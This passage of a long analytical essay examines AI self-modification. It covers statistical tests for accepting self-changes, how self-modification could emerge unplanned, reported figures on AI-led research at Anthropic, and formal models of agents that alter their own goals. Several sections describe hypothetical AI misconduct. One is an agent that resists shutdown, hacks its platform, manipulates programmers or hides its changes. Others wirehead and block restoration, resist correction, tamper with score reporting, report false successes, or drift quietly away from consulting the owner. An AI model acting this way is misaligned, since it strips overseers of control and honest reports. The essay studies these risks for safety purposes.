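This is close to Shah's picture of a system that notices and reverses its bad changes, except that designers specify how it detects them. It also shares that picture's weaknesses. The algorithm compares different periods, so it would have discarded a good change if the tasks had become harder in the last 100 hours. It also needs an intact record of earlier versions, and it can't undo the effects a bad change had on the world before it was reversed. Schmidhuber considers the algorithm theoretically much weaker than the Gödel machine, because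 it measures how useful past changes were and doesn't necessarily favour the best ones.

### Betting that a change helps

ZayxShawn observes in *PACE* (2026) that agents that rewrite their own prompts or code usually score each proposed change on a small set of problems and keep it if the score goes up. They may reuse the same problems hundreds of times. If 100 versions of an agent can each solve half of all such problems, the best score among them on a set of 40 will typically be about 28. The agent will then accept that version as a large improvement, even though it is no better than the others.

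PACE replaces this rule with a series of bets on each change. A separate language model proposes an edit to the agent's prompt, and the current and edited agents then attempt the same problems. PACE starts with a stake of 1 and, for each problem that only one agent gets right, bets half its current stake on the edited agent. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The edit replaces the current prompt only if the stake reaches 20 before the problems run out.

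The stake is an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the edit is no improvement. A high e-value is therefore evidence that the edit helps. Ville's inequality limits how often a useless edit can produce one. If *E<sub>n</sub>* is the stake after *n* bets, then for a useless edit

P(*E<sub>n</sub>* ≥ 1/α for some *n*) ≤ α

With α at 5 percent, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is because a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and stops on reaching 20 ends with at most 1 on average. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, that average would be above 1.

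The words "for some *n*" make the test "anytime-valid", meaning that the owner can look at the result after every problem and stop as soon as it is clear. An owner who checks an ordinary 5 percent test this way and stops at the first favourable result will accept useless edits much more than 5 percent of the time.

Eight wins in a row are enough to accept an edit, because 1.5<sup>8</sup> is about 25.6. With one loss, an edit needs ten wins. But an edit that wins 60 percent of the counted problems will probably fail however many problems there are, because the logarithm of the stake changes by an average of 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5 per problem, which is slightly negative. With smaller bets, the test would eventually accept this edit, but it would take longer to accept an obviously good one.

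ZayxShawn tested PACE on school arithmetic problems, using small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The acceptance rules used results on 40 problems, and a separate pool of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion model, a simpler rule that kept whatever scored higher accepted an average of 3.4 edits per run, 42 percent of which were useless or harmful. PACE accepted only the real improvement each time. Both rules raised accuracy by about 57 percentage points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points on average and the simpler rule 54, but ZayxShawn notes that this gap is within the variation between runs.

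A second experiment made the agents' answers partly random and left no large improvement to find. The simpler rule now accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run on average, depending on the model, and 72 to 100 percent of them didn't help when checked on the separate pool. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed about where it started.

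The experiments used small models and were each run three to five times, but the difference in how many edits the rules accepted is too large to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from using a proper test, since an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE. PACE's main advantage was that it could stop early, and in the first experiment it used about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the simpler rule.

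PACE also missed some possible gains. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, removing it could gain about 18 points. PACE gained 14 and accepted no useless edits. The simpler rule gained all 18, but 17 percent of the edits it accepted did harm. ZayxShawn suggests a less strict setting when real gains are small and missing one is worse than accepting a bad edit.

The guarantee applies to one edit at a time, so a system that tests 100 useless edits could still accept up to five on average. It also assumes that a useless edit is as likely to lose as to win on these particular problems. This assumption may fail if the proposer learns which of the 40 problems the agent gets wrong and writes edits that help only with those.

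### A budget for a lifetime of changes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system has a fixed error budget, such as 5 percent, for all the changes it will ever test, which limits the chance that it ever accepts a change that is not an improvement.

Any method can propose a change, and the system may first screen proposals using little compute. Before it sees any test results, it freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and sets aside part of the budget. Both versions then work on the same freshly drawn tasks. The candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence is strong enough for that share of the budget. The test uses up that share whatever the result, even if it crashes, so the system can't gain extra chances by restarting.

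One way to divide a total budget δ is to give the *k*th attempt

α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

These shares add up to δ however many attempts there are, because each equals δ/*k* − δ/(*k* + 1) and all the later terms cancel. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ. With a 5 percent budget and PACE's bets, the requirement would rise like this:

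| Attempt | Share of the budget used | E-value needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

When a change beats the current version in nearly every test, the hundredth attempt needs only about three times as much testing as the first. The increase is far larger for changes that are only marginally better.

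Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates integrals and can adjust how finely it divides them. They knew exactly how good each setting was, so they could count the mistakes. In 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, a program that relied on a quick check of eight tasks accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of runs. With the budget, the program accepted no bad changes and reached a slightly higher final success rate (77.7 percent, compared with 75.8), but it needed about nine times as many test results. Testing each change at the 5 percent level, with no overall budget, did equally well with fewer test results. A program that rejected every change kept a success rate of 47.2 percent. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even the quick check made no mistakes, and the budget only added testing.

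The budgeted test did worse in a simulation with weaker improvements. Each run offered about 18 good changes among 40 proposals, and the test could use at most 512 observations per change. Where the largest gains were small, testing each change at the 5 percent level accepted 1.3 good changes per run, while the budgeted test accepted only 0.3 and produced about a quarter of the total improvement. The budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.95 percent to 0.15 percent, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Testing without a budget accepted a harmful change in only one of the 2,000 runs.

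Part of the problem was that the bet was too large for such small gains, as with the edit that wins 60 percent of the time. By the tenth attempt, the budgeted test had a 4.6 percent chance of accepting one of these improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best test this strict, with so few observations, would have had at most a 14.6 percent chance. This protocol is too strict in the way Shah predicted for a system whose improvements are mostly small.

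The budget also counts a useless change and a disastrous one as the same error. An owner might do better to allow more mistakes in edits that are easy to reverse, such as changes to a prompt's wording, and be strictest about edits to the test step or the backups.

Wu and colleagues also ran the protocol on a small image classifier. In the first round, the system trained three continuations of itself at different learning rates, and the best one beat the original by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws. The system adopted that version and trained three more from it. The best of these had looked 0.4 points better in development, but the test showed no difference, so the system kept its current version. This shows that a real learning system can follow the steps, but two attempts give very little evidence of how often it would make mistakes in the long run.

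The successful test justified accepting one set of weights, but not adopting the lower learning rate that had produced them. A system that trained all its successors at that rate because of this result would be making a different change, and would need to compare many fresh training runs to justify it.

### Certificates for a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' method in an agent that repairs real software. The agent's language model stays fixed, but the agent can modify the scaffold and its preferences among a few short strategy instructions. Each decision produces a certificate, which is a record of what the system decided and how much of the error budget it used.

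The language model itself proposes changes to the scaffold, such as how many steps the agent may take or how long it may read code before it has to start editing. The old and new scaffolds attempt the same tasks with matching random seeds. The system then calculates a lower bound for the improvement, which stays valid however often the system looks at the results, and accepts the change if

lower bound − ε*W*<sub>1</sub> ≥ −tolerance

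*W*<sub>1</sub> measures how much the change altered the spread of the agent's scores. The correction is needed because an agent that behaves differently may also change the conditions of its later tests. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody can reliably estimate ε, the strength of this effect, while the agent is running. Whether the overall guarantee still holds when the agent's choices shape the tests is, in Sengupta's words, an "open conjecture".

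If the evidence falls short, the system reports "no solution found" and keeps the old scaffold. It may keep doing this forever. It also makes no change once the budget runs out.

Sengupta divides the budget by a formula that doesn't require knowing the number of attempts in advance:

δ<sub>*k*</sub> = δ<sub>0</sub> / [*Z* *k* log²(*k* + 1)]

The constant *Z* has to be about 3.39 for the shares to add up to δ<sub>0</sub>. Sengupta points out that with 2, an obvious choice, their sum would exceed δ<sub>0</sub> by about 69 percent. A protocol with that mistake would look strict and run normally, and its results would not reveal the problem.

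The tolerance introduces a different risk, which is that small losses can add up. If each version may be 1 point worse than the last, twenty edits could lower the score by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. The tolerance exists because accepting a version that might be slightly worse makes sense when the edit is meant to save time. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon with studying this gradual decline in 2021 in medical prediction software, where it is known as bio-creep. One remedy is to compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest one.

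Sengupta tested the agent on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the agent solved 34 tasks with its self-improvement methods switched on and 29 with them off. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 and 24 respectively. But these gains can't be due to the test for scaffold changes, because Sengupta had turned it off. One round of that test took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other methods together.

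In a separate run with GPT-5.5 that used only this test, the system accepted no changes. That run solved 36 tasks, the most of any. Sengupta attributes the result to chance, since the agent was effectively running the version that had solved 29. The seven-task difference between two runs of the same agent is larger than the five-task gain from the self-improvement methods, so a single run of each can't establish that those methods helped. With this much variation, a rule that kept whichever version scored higher could easily have kept a change that didn't help.

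A simpler test did prove useful. Many of the agent's edits failed because it searched for text that wasn't in the file, mostly code that an earlier edit had already replaced. At first, the agent appeared to have copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines, so stripping them seemed an obvious repair. The system tested this repair on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them. Sengupta thinks a person would have adopted it.

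### When the system can become more complex without limit

A change can raise a system's score on test problems and still leave it less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how this happens when a system can keep enlarging the range of answers it can give.

In their example, a program sorts points on a line into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree *d* can produce every possible grouping of *d* + 1 points. With 200 examples, the program can therefore keep raising the degree until it fits them all perfectly, even if the groups were assigned at random. In that case, the higher score doesn't make the program any better at sorting new points.

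The coding agent could do the same with its 200 old tasks by adding a special rule for each one it fails. Each rule would raise its score, and the agent may end up scoring 200 out of 200 with no more ability than it had at the start.

The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can group in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system can be guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever process generates them, if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through its own modifications has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because each version could consist of a single simple rule while the versions it could reach together included a rule to match any set of answers.

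They propose a protocol with two requirements. The new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. It must also reduce the error on a separate set of *n* examples by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε allows for chance. Apart from a constant factor,

ε ≈ √[(*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Taking that factor as 1, with 10,000 examples and δ at 5 percent, a limit of *K* = 10 makes 2ε about 7 percentage points. With *K* = 1,000 it is about 63 points, so a system that already gets half its answers right could never qualify. The more the designers let a system become, the larger an improvement has to be before they can trust it.

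Unlike an error budget, the allowance ε covers every rule in the family at once, so the system can use the same examples to test any number of changes, provided the designers chose the family and the thresholds before looking at the examples. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 1 percentage point, the system can make at most 20 changes.

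The theorem is about guarantees that hold for any source of examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better on new examples than worst-case results suggest. A self-modifying system without a limit might therefore do well too, but its test scores alone would not be enough to establish that.

The limit also needs protection from the system. A system that gains from becoming more complex has a reason to weaken the rule that stops it, so Wang and colleagues require designers either to make the rule unchangeable or to ensure that every change to it preserves the limit. Wu and colleagues keep the scoring, the test data and the record of the budget where the system can't modify them, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko's code.

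### How much of the dilemma remains

With these protocols, an owner can deliberately make Shah's choice between too lax and too strict. The integral program made no false acceptances and achieved nearly all the available improvement. In the simulation with small gains, the same protocol missed almost all the available improvement. The results differed because of the size of the improvements relative to the number of tests the system could run.

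There is some dispute over what happens in the very long run. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an endless series of changes. Let δ<sub>*n*</sub> be the chance of accepting the *n*th change if it is unsafe, and TPR<sub>*n*</sub> the chance of accepting it if it is beneficial. The conditions are

Σ δ<sub>*n*</sub> < ∞ and Σ TPR<sub>*n*</sub> = ∞

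The first condition leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change, and the second lets improvements continue indefinitely. The paper's strongest negative result is that a protocol can't satisfy both if its risk falls in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>*p*</sup> with *p* greater than 1, as it does in the first budget formula above.

Wu and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion. They show that a budget like theirs leads to only a finite number of accepted changes if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be. Without such a limit, the system can keep improving by using more tasks each time. They calculate that a simple test will detect an improvement of μ, with at most a β chance of missing it, if the number of tasks exceeds

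(2/μ²) [√ln(1/α<sub>*k*</sub>) + √ln(1/β)]²

For a 2-point improvement and an 80 percent chance of success, the test needs about 51,000 tasks on the first attempt, 113,000 on the hundredth and 174,000 on the ten-thousandth. The number of tasks therefore grows slowly with the number of attempts. The greater difficulty is that improvements may get smaller as a system gets better, because halving μ quadruples the number of tasks needed. A protocol could then become too strict because confirming the remaining improvements would take more tasks than anyone can run.

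These protocols' guarantees apply only to the score that the designers chose, so more tests don't help when that score measures the wrong thing. A coding agent scored on reported successes could win bet after bet by always reporting success, and the e-value would soon be high enough for any budget. Even an accurate average can hide a rare disaster, and Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

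None of these protocols requires the AI to be cautious, because the caution is in a layer that the AI can't change. The commenter in 2018 doubted that researchers would bother to build such a layer, and ZayxShawn's account of how most self-modifying agents accept changes suggests this doubt was reasonable. But the protocols use standard statistics, so a general reasoner of the kind Shah imagined could apply them to itself without inventing a new theory. It would still have to work out what to measure, and for a change to its own values it might need the theory that the commenter thought it would lack.

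## Whether self-modification appears without being built in

Designers will write a protocol for self-modification only if they expect the system to modify itself. If a system develops the ability without being designed to have it, there may be no acceptance test. Shah expected the ability to appear this way, and he relied on the system's own caution in place of a protocol.

To modify itself, a system must be able to produce a changed version of itself, have the access needed to replace the current version, and have some reason to do so. Developers can give a system the ability without intending to give it the access or the reason.

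### Writing code and replacing oneself

An AI is a program, so an AI that can write and run programs can apparently write a changed version of itself. If it can't change its own files, it could write a new program from scratch, start it and shut itself down. If it can't start other programs either, it could work through the new program's steps in its own reasoning and act on the results. That would be slower, but the dangers would be much the same. On this view, self-modification comes with the ability to program, and developers have to work to prevent it.

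The reply is that an AI may be able to write code without having permission to install it. A web page can carry out almost any calculation, but it can't replace the browser that displays it, because the browser gives it no access to the necessary files. Even if the page drew a picture of a different browser, the real one would still be in control. An AI could consist of a part that thinks, a part that chooses between options, and a store of beliefs. If none of the options alters these parts, any code the AI writes to change them will never take effect.

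But an AI that can't install its own code could persuade someone with access to do it, just as web pages persuade people to install harmful programs every day. Developers could train their staff to distrust anything the AI chooses to tell them. They could also rely on information it doesn't choose, for example by looking up the probability it has stored for a conjecture instead of asking its opinion. Such checks work only if the AI can't alter what it has stored, and an AI that can delete its own memories already has some control over that.

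It is also hard to say which program counts as the system itself. Suppose program A improves program B, B improves C, and C improves A. The group has improved itself even though no program has edited its own files. A rule that only stops each program from changing its own files would allow this.

The coding agent can already edit its scaffold without a special routine for self-modification, because editing code is its job. But its weights usually sit on the developer's servers, where it can't read or replace them, and its owner couldn't afford the computing power to train a comparable network. The argument from writing code therefore applies to the scaffold and the memory, and the reply applies to the weights. An agent that helps an AI company with research, however, may edit the code that trains its successor.

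### Reasons to change oneself

Access matters less if the system has no reason to use it. According to Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences will form aims about its own code once it understands that it has code and that the code affects its goals, unless something prevents this. In its example, an agent that only wants to make paperclips has a shutdown procedure in its code. The agent will not want the procedure to run, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Its wishes to survive and to edit itself follow from wanting paperclips, without anyone having built them in.

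Omohundro had already predicted a drive towards self-improvement. The Arbital entry lists what such an agent might try if it had no direct access to its code. It could break into the platform it runs on, use a robot to operate a console with special privileges, manipulate its programmers into making the change, or build another agent with the code it prefers. If it understood that its programmers have beliefs, it might also hide what it had done. These are much the same routes that weaken the comparison with a web page, and the predicted drive would give the agent a motive to use them.

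The strength of an agent's motive to modify itself depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Suppose the coding agent could spend an hour on an edit that saves it one minute per task. It would recover that hour after 60 tasks. An agent that cares only about finishing today's single task has no reason to make the edit, while one that wants the owner's software to keep improving for years has a good reason. Shah doubted that powerful systems would look like explicit maximisers, and if he was right, the motive might be weak or absent in many of them. But a weak motive can be enough when a change takes little effort, and an agent without the motive can still modify itself because its owner tells it to.

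### Changes that no one decides on

The Arbital entry also describes how a system could change itself without intending to. If the system optimises for a result *Y*, and an internal property *X* affects *Y*, the optimisation can alter *X* even though the system has no explicit model of how *X* affects *Y*.

Suppose the coding agent keeps many short notes in memory and deletes any note it used in a session that ran over an hour. Some notes make it more likely to stop and ask its owner a question, which takes time. With invented figures, a session that uses one of these notes finishes within the hour 60 percent of the time, and a session that uses any other note does so 80 percent of the time. After ten uses, a note that prompts questions has a 0.6 percent chance of having survived (0.6<sup>10</sup>), and any other note has a 10.7 percent chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The notes that prompt questions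 have become about 18 times rarer relative to the rest, so by trying to be quick, the agent has also made itself less likely to consult its owner.

This is a difficulty for Shah's prediction, because his reasoner takes care only once it sees that it is about to change its own behaviour. The agent with the notes knows that it deletes them, but it doesn't see that this changes how often it asks for help, so nothing prompts it to try the change on a copy. A general reasoner could work out the connection if it looked, and a person reviewing the notes might spot it too, but both would first have to think that tidying a memory file calls for care.

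### What developers built

In the comments on Zhu's 2018 post *Another take on agent foundations formalizing zero shot*, Shah described a commenter as predicting that researchers would add a self-modification routine. The commenter was less specific, but did call Eurisko the sort of thing AI programmers would make by default. Shah's own prediction was that a general system might take on the task of improving itself, "with very high confidence that the proposed improvement will work".

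By 2026 the leading developers had built something close to Shah's general system. The same models that answer letters and repair websites also write training code and run experiments on new models, and their skill at AI research comes largely from their skill at programming. But Shah also imagined researchers who hardly thought about self-improvement, which no longer describes these companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' work under human direction. It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The commenter's routine also exists, in research systems designed to rewrite their own scaffolds.

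The "very high confidence" part of Shah's forecast is harder to find in practice. People ask these models to improve AI systems because the improvements are often useful, and then check the results with tests and reviews. A model left alone might also be careful, but this practice doesn't show that it would be.

### How much of the research the models do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent by August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, and none of the work was rated fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to make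 the ratings. A constant bias in their judgment would affect both months, so it wouldn't easily explain the whole rise, but it could make the 26 percent too high or too low.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided outside evidence in November. Its staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated AI's share at about 80 percent. Taken literally, that means progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from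 AI, since 80 percent of the additional 0.9 is 0.72.

The Indian Express also notes that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress only about doubled. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast must still wait for experiments to run. The 26 percent, like any figure for work done, should therefore not be read as a measure of how much faster a system is improving its successors.

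Others can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, although they could share their broadest conclusions freely. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

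Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A developer meets it if AI helps produce two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year, or if one model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

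METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. This uncertainty is relevant to whether self-modification would appear without warning. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. If a company that measures its own progress closely can miss such a change, it could also be slow to notice that its models had moved from helping with their successors to largely designing them.

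### Who decides to adopt a change

According to The Indian Express, people at Anthropic still control the process, and much of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Most of what the figures describe is therefore only partly self-modification, because the model proposes changes and people approve them. None of the figures counts models that decided, unasked, to change their own training. Models became able to improve AI as a by-product of general skill, but developers gave them the access and the reason to do it.

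Human approval may weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* give different shares, but both describe human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review is 71 percent of that. Even if writing took no time, the total would still be two hours. To go faster, a company has to shorten the review, have an AI do some of it, or let some changes through unread.

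As these steps accumulate, a person's approval can mean less. The reviewer may see only a summary and test results from a program, both written by AI. Anthropic has warned investors that it may lose visibility into some processes, which could become difficult for people to understand and control. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch for concerning behaviour by its staff and its AI systems. This would catch changes that no human has time to read, but the monitoring model may share blind spots with the model it monitors if both come from the same training.

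The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people control the direction, or AI systems improve themselves fully. Anthropic places itself in the second. Because of the review bottleneck, the second could lead to the third in small steps, each of which would look like an ordinary way to save time.

### Written rules for a general reasoner

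Developers have also begun to give models instructions about their own training. In its constitution for Claude, a description of how Claude should think and behave published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When Claude helps develop other models, Anthropic wants it to follow those people's intentions and not use the work to preserve its own traits. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep its work, and the models it helps build, understandable to humans. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about training, but in the 2025 text OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation, the avoidance of shutdown or the accumulation of resources as ends in themselves.

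These rules combine the two approaches that Shah contrasted. Designers wrote them in advance, like a protocol, but a general reasoner has to interpret them. The coding agent could fix a typo in its scaffold without asking, because no sensible owner would object, but ask before changing the test step. An interpreted rule allows this distinction, which a fixed list of permitted files couldn't make, so it has some chance of being neither too lax nor too strict.

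The rules also give the model a little of what the commenter thought it would lack, because a model that has learned that changes to its values need permission doesn't have to discover for itself that they are dangerous. A model that accepts correction from people, which the constitution also calls for, would not defend its goals in the way Omohundro described.

But an acceptance test doesn't depend on the system's compliance, while a written rule works only if training has made the model follow it and the model recognises when it applies. The agent that deletes slow notes wouldn't detect that it was breaking a rule, because it doesn't detect that the deletions change how readily it asks for help. Its owner would need to check the behaviour directly, for example by counting how often the agent asks questions each month.

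The rules also make Shah's prediction harder to test. If Claude asks permission before changing its own instructions, it may have worked out the danger from its understanding of how it is built, or it may have learned what its developer wants. To tell these apart, researchers would need to study capable models never taught such rules, or find risky kinds of self-modification that the rules don't cover.

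## Whether the power to change oneself arrives before the understanding of its dangers

An AI system that learns to modify itself as a by-product of general skill might learn the dangers the same way. The commenter in 2018 expected it to learn them later, after it had already had a chance to harm itself. Whether it would learn them in time depends partly on how much there is to understand, and mathematical models of self-modifying agents show this fairly precisely for simple cases.

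### Three ways to value a future self

Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems will protect their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed his argument mathematically to find out when it holds.

In their model, an agent acts, observes the result, and acts again. Each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The utility function gives every step a score *u* between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less:

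*u*<sub>1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*u*<sub>3</sub> + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the agent impatient. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

An agent that might change its utility function needs a way to score a future in which it has done so. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that do this differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step using the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it would keep choosing as it does now, whatever it changes. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it would do after the change.

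Their example is a general AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, the AI can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each step is a whole game, that the AI now wins 60 percent of its games, and that after the change it would stop trying and win 5 percent. With γ at 0.9, the three agents would value the games that follow like this:

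| Agent | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it changes its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

After the change, the hedonistic agent has nothing left to do except stop people from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to control. The ignorant agent may ruin itself by accident, because it sees no difference between a harmful change and no change.

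Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent is safe in the sense that, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will be just as good, judged by the original utility function. Adopting a worse policy would itself be a bad action, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each one after it. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition.

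A realistic agent can still replace a slow routine with a faster one that makes the same choices. Designers therefore don't have to penalise all self-modification, which would also prevent useful changes.

### What the safe agent has to know

The theorem's three main assumptions are that the agent always finds the best action, that its utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on which modifications it has made, and that it knows how each modification would affect its later choices.

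The last assumption excludes the commenter's case, in which a system thinks a change affects only its actions when it also affects its values. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Their result shows that the sensible system Shah described is possible in principle, and it identifies what such a system would have to know. It doesn't show that a system would learn this before its first dangerous change.

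They also argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the other two agents. Designers who treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant agent. Those who build it to maximise whatever score it has at each step may build a hedonistic one. This is a problem for Shah's view, because he was imagining researchers who hardly think about self-modification. However, he expected the system to learn about itself, while these agents evaluate the future by a formula their designers chose.

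Learning about itself might not be enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could include its own modifications in its model of the world and still choose as if it were ignorant of them. The coding agent might correctly explain, if asked, that its notes shape its later behaviour, but it could then shorten them to save time without taking this into account.

Even the realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function, as the agents Omohundro described would. If its designers built it to revise its goals as it learns more about what people want, it may modify itself to stop the revisions. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, because these usually lower its expected score, and then never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports who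 won, because tampering leaves its utility function unchanged.

### Small errors that grow

No real system always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but made the agent slightly imperfect in one of four ways. They calculated the most it could lose, looking ahead from step *t*:

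| Imperfection | Size of the error | Greatest loss from step *t* on | Can it grow with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Up to ε below the best expected total | ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | Up to ε in each step's score | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Wrong beliefs | Up to ε in the probabilities of what it will observe next | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
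| Impatience | A discount factor that is too low | An amount that depends on the two discount factors | No |

The first result assumes only that the agent starts out within ε of the best total. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. That discounted loss can't exceed ε, so δ can't exceed ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Since γ is less than 1, the limit on δ grows exponentially with *t*.

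Suppose γ is 0.9, so the best possible total is 10, and the agent starts within 0.1 of it. The agent could act perfectly for 44 steps and score nothing after that. Measured from the start, this lowers its total by only 10 × 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or about 0.097, which is within the 0.1 limit. But at step 45 it loses everything that was still available. Making the agent ten times more accurate at the start would delay this by only 22 steps.

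An agent that can't modify itself and whose choices are within 0.1 of the best in every situation will still choose that well at step 45. By then, a self-modifying agent may have replaced whatever made its early choices good.

The other three results assume that the agent chooses perfectly given what it believes and wants. It never adopts a policy that looks worse to it, so its later versions choose as well as the first one did, by the same slightly mistaken standard. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. The ability to modify itself doesn't add to the loss. If there are no errors in choosing, Tětek and colleagues recover the earlier safety theorem, although they show that it holds with probability 1 rather than in every conceivable case.

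In this model, wrong beliefs about how the world will respond don't make the loss grow. The agent still knows exactly which policy each modification will install, and the commenter was worried about false beliefs on that point. A system that misunderstood what a change would do to it would choose the wrong modification, which is more like the imperfection that can make the loss grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say they don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that people cannot correct it. Shah expected people to keep correcting the systems they use, which might stop the decline early.

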